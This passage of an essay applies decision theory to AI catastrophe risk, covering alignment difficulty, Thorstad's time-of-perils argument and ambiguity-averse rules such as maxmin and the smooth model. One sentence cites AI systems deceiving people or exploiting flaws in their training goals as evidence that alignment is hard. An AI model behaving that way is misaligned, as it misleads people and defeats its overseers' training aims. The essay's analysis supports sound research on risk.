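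Hubinger expects little risk to remain in the easy worlds, so under the rule most of the possible gain is in the hard ones. That expectation depends on developers doing the easy work, and one critic replied that they won't manage even that unless they and governments take extinction risk more seriously. If the critic is right, the ranking of projects could reverse. For example, if the safer world in the first table had a risk of 10% rather than 1% because developers neglected simple precautions, fixing obvious faults would lower the expected risk by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for research on hidden faults.

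More money may also be the wrong response to a harder problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) roughly estimates, with the help of language models, how much work each of Olah's comparison problems took or might take. Steam engine safety took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took more than three million. P vs. NP might need only 6,000 to 60,000, but few people can do the work, and a solution probably needs new ideas that money can't reliably buy. AI safety has had about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far.

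According to the post, clear evidence that alignment is an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more funding, since Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money. Clear evidence that alignment resembles P vs. NP, or is impossible, would instead justify enforcing a pause before AGI. The author guesses that alignment is harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo, and that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. He proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. The person-year figures are too rough to establish how hard alignment is, but whether more money would help solve it matters to any funder.

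*Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* argues for spreading researchers across the levels. Someone who can make progress on an easy version of the problem may make none on the worst case, so moving everyone to the hardest version would waste some of their talents. A funder does better to place each additional researcher where that person would lower the expected risk most, given their skills and how many people already work there. Matching the number of researchers at each level to its probability would, in the decision example, assign 60% of them to a world that supplies only 0.6 of the 10 points of risk.

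The allocation should also change with new evidence about how hard alignment is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes making it a central priority to assess this difficulty, with agreed measures of progress. Developers struggling to stop systems from deceiving people or exploiting flaws in their training goals would be evidence that alignment is hard, while methods that kept working as models grew would be evidence that it is easier. A project that recognised early enough that it was not on track could stop before a catastrophe.

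### Later risk and the value of surviving now

The calculations above treat a catastrophe as an equal loss in every world. For someone who values future centuries, the loss also depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high risk can therefore make safety work less valuable.

He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The expected length of the future, counting the century in which the catastrophe comes, is 1/r centuries. At a certain 10% per century, that is 10 centuries. If the risk has an even chance of being 1% or 19% in every century, it is

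0.5 × 1/0.01 + 0.5 × 1/0.19 ≈ 53 centuries,

although the average risk is still 10%. As with the unknown rate over many centuries, the low-risk world accounts for most of the long futures. (Thorstad's own formula, (1 − r)/r, doesn't count the century of the catastrophe, so it gives about 52 and 9.)

Surviving the present century is also worth 1/r centuries in this model, because survivors get this century and all the expected later ones. Halving this century's risk lowers it by r/2, so it is worth r/2 × 1/r, or half a century, for any r, whether 2% or 20%. Removing one percentage point from this century's risk is worth a whole century if r is 1%, but a tenth of a century if r is 10%.

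These results assume that the risk stays the same after this century. If it can change, the relation between present and later risk also matters. Suppose each risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% per century, and a project halves only the present risk.

| Present and later risk | Value of halving the present risk, in centuries |
|---|---|
| Always equal | 0.5 |
| Independent | 2.6 |
| One low whenever the other is high | 4.8 |

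The average present risk and average later risk are 10% in every row, but the project is most valuable in the last row because it can do the most where there is a long future to save. Someone who cares only about people alive today can ignore the difference between the rows, since a catastrophe this century would be about equally bad for those people in all three cases.

*High risk, low reward* uses the term "time of perils" for the case where risk is high now but low later. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and 0.1% afterwards, and a project removes a tenth of this century's risk. Thorstad calculates that the project is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. The person should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but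 if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short enough, or the later risk low enough, for safety work to have astronomical value. He argues that neither the hope that humanity will become wiser nor an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety supports a large enough fall in risk. One of his reasons is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the worry is about new technology. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

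*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that we should give a non-trivial probability to a future in which the risk of extinction is close to zero, and that very advanced AI could bring it about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, and that it otherwise stays at 10%. Surviving this century is then worth

0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 1,009 centuries.

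Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, makes a similar point about the annual risk of extinction, on which the economists Nicholas Stern and Yew-Kwang Ng disagreed. Stern used 0.1%, which Ng thought was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the expected length of the future is (1,000 + 10,000)/2 = 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% would give the same expected length, and that risk is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

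Thorstad thinks such a safe future is implausible, and that its defenders need much better evidence before it deserves much credence. But the possibility still matters unless its probability is very low. If the chance of lasting safety in the example were one in 1,000 instead of 10%, surviving this century would still be worth about 20 centuries, twice as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 10%.

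## Decision rules that give weight to uncertainty itself

Someone who maximizes expected utility would take the same measures against a known 10% risk of catastrophe as against a risk that is widely uncertain but has a mean of 10%, provided that each measure removes the same share of the risk whatever the true risk is, and that nobody can learn more before acting. Some people think the uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones with the same mean, and they have built decision rules that allow for it.

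### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each contain 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is unknown. If drawing a red ball wins $10, many people would rather draw from the first urn. They also prefer the first urn if black wins instead. But if they think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, they should think black has more than a 50% chance there, and switch to the second urn when black wins.

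Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that in such situations many reasonable people do not act on any probabilities. Another of his examples uses only one urn, which holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Each bet pays $10 if the ball drawn has a winning colour.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | between 0 and 2/3 |
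| Black or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". If black is more likely than red, however, "black or yellow" must be more likely than "red or yellow". Together, the two choices violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a result that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Here, adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference, even though both bets then have the same result if yellow comes up.

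### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits these choices. It gives an option f the value

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], with the minimum taken over all P in C.

Here u is the person's utility for each outcome, P is a probability distribution over states of the world, E_P is the average under P, and C is the set of distributions the person takes seriously. For each option, the person works out the expected utility under every distribution in C and keeps the lowest. They choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In the urn with three colours, black has a 1/3 chance of winning, while red has zero chance in the worst case. "Red or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, while "black or yellow" has only a 1/3 chance in the worst case.

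Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences. One of them, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options never considers a random mixture of them worse than either. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow are equally ambiguous, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

In the decision example, the risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 23.5%, and a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units. If C contains both risks, a person who follows maxmin acts as if the risk were 23.5%. They would sacrifice up to 11.75 units for the measure that halves the risk, compared with 5 under expected utility. The 60% and 40% weights on the two worlds do not affect this result. If the person fully trusted those weights, C would contain only the weighted average, 10%, and maxmin would agree with expected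 utility.

### The smooth ambiguity model

A less extreme rule uses the weights but still penalises the spread. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give an option the value

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The Greek letter π stands for a probability distribution that might be the right one, and E_π[u(f)] is the expected utility of the option if it is. The function φ converts each of these expected utilities into another number. E_μ then averages the results, using the person's weights μ on the different distributions. Without the safety measure, the two worlds have expected utilities of −1 and −23.5, so

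V = 0.6 × φ(−1) + 0.4 × φ(−23.5).

If φ is a straight line, the rule agrees with expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, a shortfall below the average counts for more than an equal gain above it. To motivate this, Klibanoff and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That person may regard the 20% as a much less informed guess than a 20% chance in a lottery, and want to be more careful about it.

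One special case is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where α measures how strongly the person dislikes ambiguity. The known risk that this person would consider equally bad, in percent, is

(1/α) × ln(0.6e^α + 0.4e^(23.5α)).

| α | Known risk considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10.6% |
| 0.05 | 13.1% |
| 0.1 | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% |
| No upper limit | approaches 23.5% |

The result always lies between the mean and the maxmin figure. With α at 0.1, the person acts as if the high-risk world had a weight of about 66% instead of 40%. They would pay up to 9.25 units for the safety measure. This is more than half of 15.8 because halving both risks also halves the gap between them.

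Klibanoff and colleagues represent beliefs with μ and the attitude to ambiguity with φ. They see this separation as an advantage over maxmin. Under maxmin, a larger set C could mean that someone knows less or that they are more cautious, and we can't tell which from their choices.

### More weight near zero at the same mean

If the mean stays at 10% while more of the weight moves towards zero, the remaining worlds must become more dangerous. Under both rules, that shift towards low simulated risks is therefore a reason for more concern, not less. The next table uses α = 0.1 for the smooth rule and applies maxmin to all the listed risks.

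| Possible risks, with a mean of 10% | Weight at 1% or below | Smooth model acts on | Maxmin acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for certain | none | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of 5% or 15% | none | 11.2% | 15% |
| 60% chance of 1%, 40% chance of 23.5% | 60% | 15.8% | 23.5% |
| 80% chance of 0%, 20% chance of 50% | 80% | 34.2% | 50% |
| 90% chance of 0%, 10% chance of 100% | 90% | 77.0% | 100% |

The earlier argument with four premises, each at 10% or 90%, has a mean of 6.25%, but someone who follows the smooth model with the same α would treat it like a known risk of about 38%.

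Even at a fixed mean, the weight near zero does not always determine the smooth model's figure. An even chance of 0% or 20% averages 10%, as does a 90% chance of 2% with a 10% chance of 82%. Only the first distribution has any weight at zero, but the smooth model gives about 14% for the first and 59% for the second, because the second has a much worse extreme. If weight moves to zero and nothing else changes, both the mean and the smooth model's figure fall.

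### When ambiguity aversion argues against a precaution

Disliking ambiguity does not always lead to more safety work. Suppose a project would remove the whole risk in the 1% world and do nothing in the 23.5% world. It is worth 0.6 units under expected utility, but only 0.13 under the smooth model with α at 0.1, and nothing under maxmin. The last two rules value it less because it improves only the world that already looks good, which widens the gap between the two worlds.

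A policy's effect on the risk can also be uncertain. Suppose the risk is known to be 10%, and a policy is equally likely to reduce it to 1% or increase it to 15%. The mean falls to 8%, so the policy is worth up to 2 units under expected utility. But the new prospect is equivalent to a known risk of about 10.3% under the smooth model and 15% under maxmin, so someone who follows either rule would reject the policy even if it were free. Restrictions on AI development would be such a policy for anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks the restrictions might increase the risk but is unsure.

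Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, give the general condition in a model where society chooses how much to cut emissions now to make a later catastrophe less likely. They measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities at each level of cuts. With the exponential φ used above, ambiguity aversion leads to larger cuts if disagreement shrinks as emissions fall, and to smaller cuts if it grows. For other forms of φ, the result also depends on how aversion to ambiguity changes as people become better off.

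### An application to climate catastrophe

Berger and colleagues tested the condition on an earlier survey that asked 12 leading climate scientists how likely warming was to cause a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a major current that carries heat northwards. Eleven answered, and eight of them gave a probability above zero. For 2°C of warming between 2000 and 2100, four gave at least 5%. For 6°C, four gave at least 50%, including two who gave 90%, but others stayed close to zero. The experts disagreed less about a cooler world, so ambiguity aversion favoured larger emissions cuts.

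They gave the experts equal weight, assumed that a collapse would cost 20% of economic output, and put the probabilities into DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In their version, one parameter measures aversion to ordinary risk and another measures aversion to not knowing which expert is right. If the two are equal, the decision maker is neutral towards ambiguity and acts on the mean. The table compares the best policy in their version with the best policy in standard DICE, which has no catastrophe.

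| Aversion to risk | Aversion to model uncertainty | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Mean probability of collapse | Probability acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.4% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 32.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 42.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In this model, ambiguity aversion matters less than risk aversion. Raising aversion to model uncertainty from 1 to 10 increases the extra cut from about 15% to 19%, while raising risk aversion by the same amount increases it to 32%. The size of the catastrophe also matters a lot. At a risk aversion of 4, going from no aversion to model uncertainty to the highest level adds 1.3% to the cuts if a collapse reduces output by 10%, but 19.8% if it reduces output by 30%.

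Ambiguity has an effect mostly because the experts disagree less as emissions fall. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that few estimates exist of how averse people are to model uncertainty, and that their analysis leaves out learning. Repeating the analysis for AI would require each expert's probability of catastrophe at several levels of precaution.

### When no single mean is available

A wide distribution is still a precise belief, and the weights of 60% and 40% in the decision example give a credence of exactly 10%. Another person may have reasons to put a weight of 20% on the high-risk world and other reasons to put 60% on it, with no way to decide between them. Their credence is imprecise, and a set of distributions represents it better than any single distribution does. By contrast, Lewis's forecaster expected to revise 0.37 after more thought but still held it as a definite best guess.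 *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys decision rules for imprecise beliefs.

If every weight from 20% to 60% on the high-risk world is admissible, the mean risk can be anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5%. The safety measure that uses 4 units is worthwhile when the mean is above 8%, which requires a weight above about 31%. The measure is therefore worthwhile under some admissible distributions but not others.

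*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. By that standard, neither paying nor refusing is better. Choosing the option with the higher minimum expected utility, as in maxmin, is subjectively rational. The worst admissible mean is 14.5%, which gives an expected loss of 14.5 units without the measure and 4 + 7.25 = 11.25 units with it, so the person pays.

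When probabilities are imprecise, the mean of the product still equals the product of the means under each admissible distribution in which the uncertainties are independent, but the means can differ between distributions. Suppose the mean for one premise could be anything from 30% to 60%, and the mean for another anything from 20% to 50%. If every combination is admissible, and the uncertainties are independent in each, the expected risk ranges from 6% to 30%. Weight near zero does not push the expected risk below the product of the means in any of these distributions.

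An average of two admissible distributions can break the identity even if each satisfies it. Mixing the lowest pair of means, 30% and 20%, equally with the highest pair, 60% and 50%, gives an expected risk of (6% + 30%)/2 = 18%, but the premises average 45% and 35%, whose product is 15.75%. The mixture makes the premises correlated, because a high value for one is evidence for the high pair, and so for a high value of the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler deal with this by requiring independence only for the extreme points of the set, the distributions that are not mixtures of others in it.

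### Objections to ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity-averse choices, unlike the mean, can depend on how finely one divides the possible worlds. If the worlds were described in enough detail, as in Pearl's description that includes all of physics, each would have a risk of 0% or 100%. Someone who followed maxmin would then treat catastrophe as certain, however low the mean was. The rules penalise uncertainty about which probability is right but not ordinary chance, so they need a principled line between the two. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest tying each distribution to an event that people could check. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. There are no such data for AI catastrophe, so an analyst would have to distinguish the worlds by other facts, such as how hard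 alignment is.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that ambiguity-averse people can end up refusing free information or letting sunk costs affect their choices. In the three-colour urn, for example, a person who follows maxmin prefers to bet on "red or yellow" rather than "black or yellow". Before they bet, someone offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they win either way. If it is not, they must choose between black and red. After they update each distribution in C, red's chance of winning ranges from zero to 2/3, while black's is at least 1/3, so they would switch to black. Seen from the start, accepting the information therefore means ending up with "black or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of 1/3, instead of "red or yellow", which has a chance of 2/3. If they foresee this, they will refuse the information.

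They could instead promise themselves to follow the original plan, but then sunk costs would affect their choices. Suppose the same person can pay $3 to add a $10 prize for yellow, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The best plan was to bet on black if they did not pay and on red if they did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that someone who sticks to their plans would choose differently depending on whether they had paid, even though the remaining bets are the same in both cases and the $3 cannot be recovered.

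Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are trade-offs, not errors. A theory can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism (choosing only by what can still happen), and dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan that looked best at the start). On his account, the person who refuses to hear about the yellow ball does value information, but values commitment more. If they could commit to red in advance, hearing the answer would do no harm. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, links the problem to the loss of other information that people had expected to receive.

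Ambiguity aversion does not lead to such a refusal in the decision about the safety measure, but it does make research look less valuable. Learning the true risk before paying 4 units was worth 2.1 units under expected utility, but it is worth about 1 unit under the smooth model with α at 0.1 and nothing under maxmin. This knowledge saves money only in the low-risk world, and both the smooth model and maxmin give that world less weight than expected utility does.

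Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that the original choices are rational. They think people bring a habit from ordinary life into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. Caution makes sense in ordinary life because someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. Fox and Tversky's *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (1995) found that the aversion to unknown odds seems to disappear when people judge such a bet on its own instead of next to one with known odds. If so, a government's caution about an uncertain risk might depend on which other risks it was considering at the time.

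Both sides accept roughly the same test of rationality, which is whether people would stand by their choices once all the consequences were explained to them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people to be embarrassed that they let sunk costs influence them and refused information. Siniscalchi says he would not be embarrassed, although he shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about letting past costs count. Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for violating Savage's principle debatable, but think many people would still make Ellsberg's choices after careful thought.
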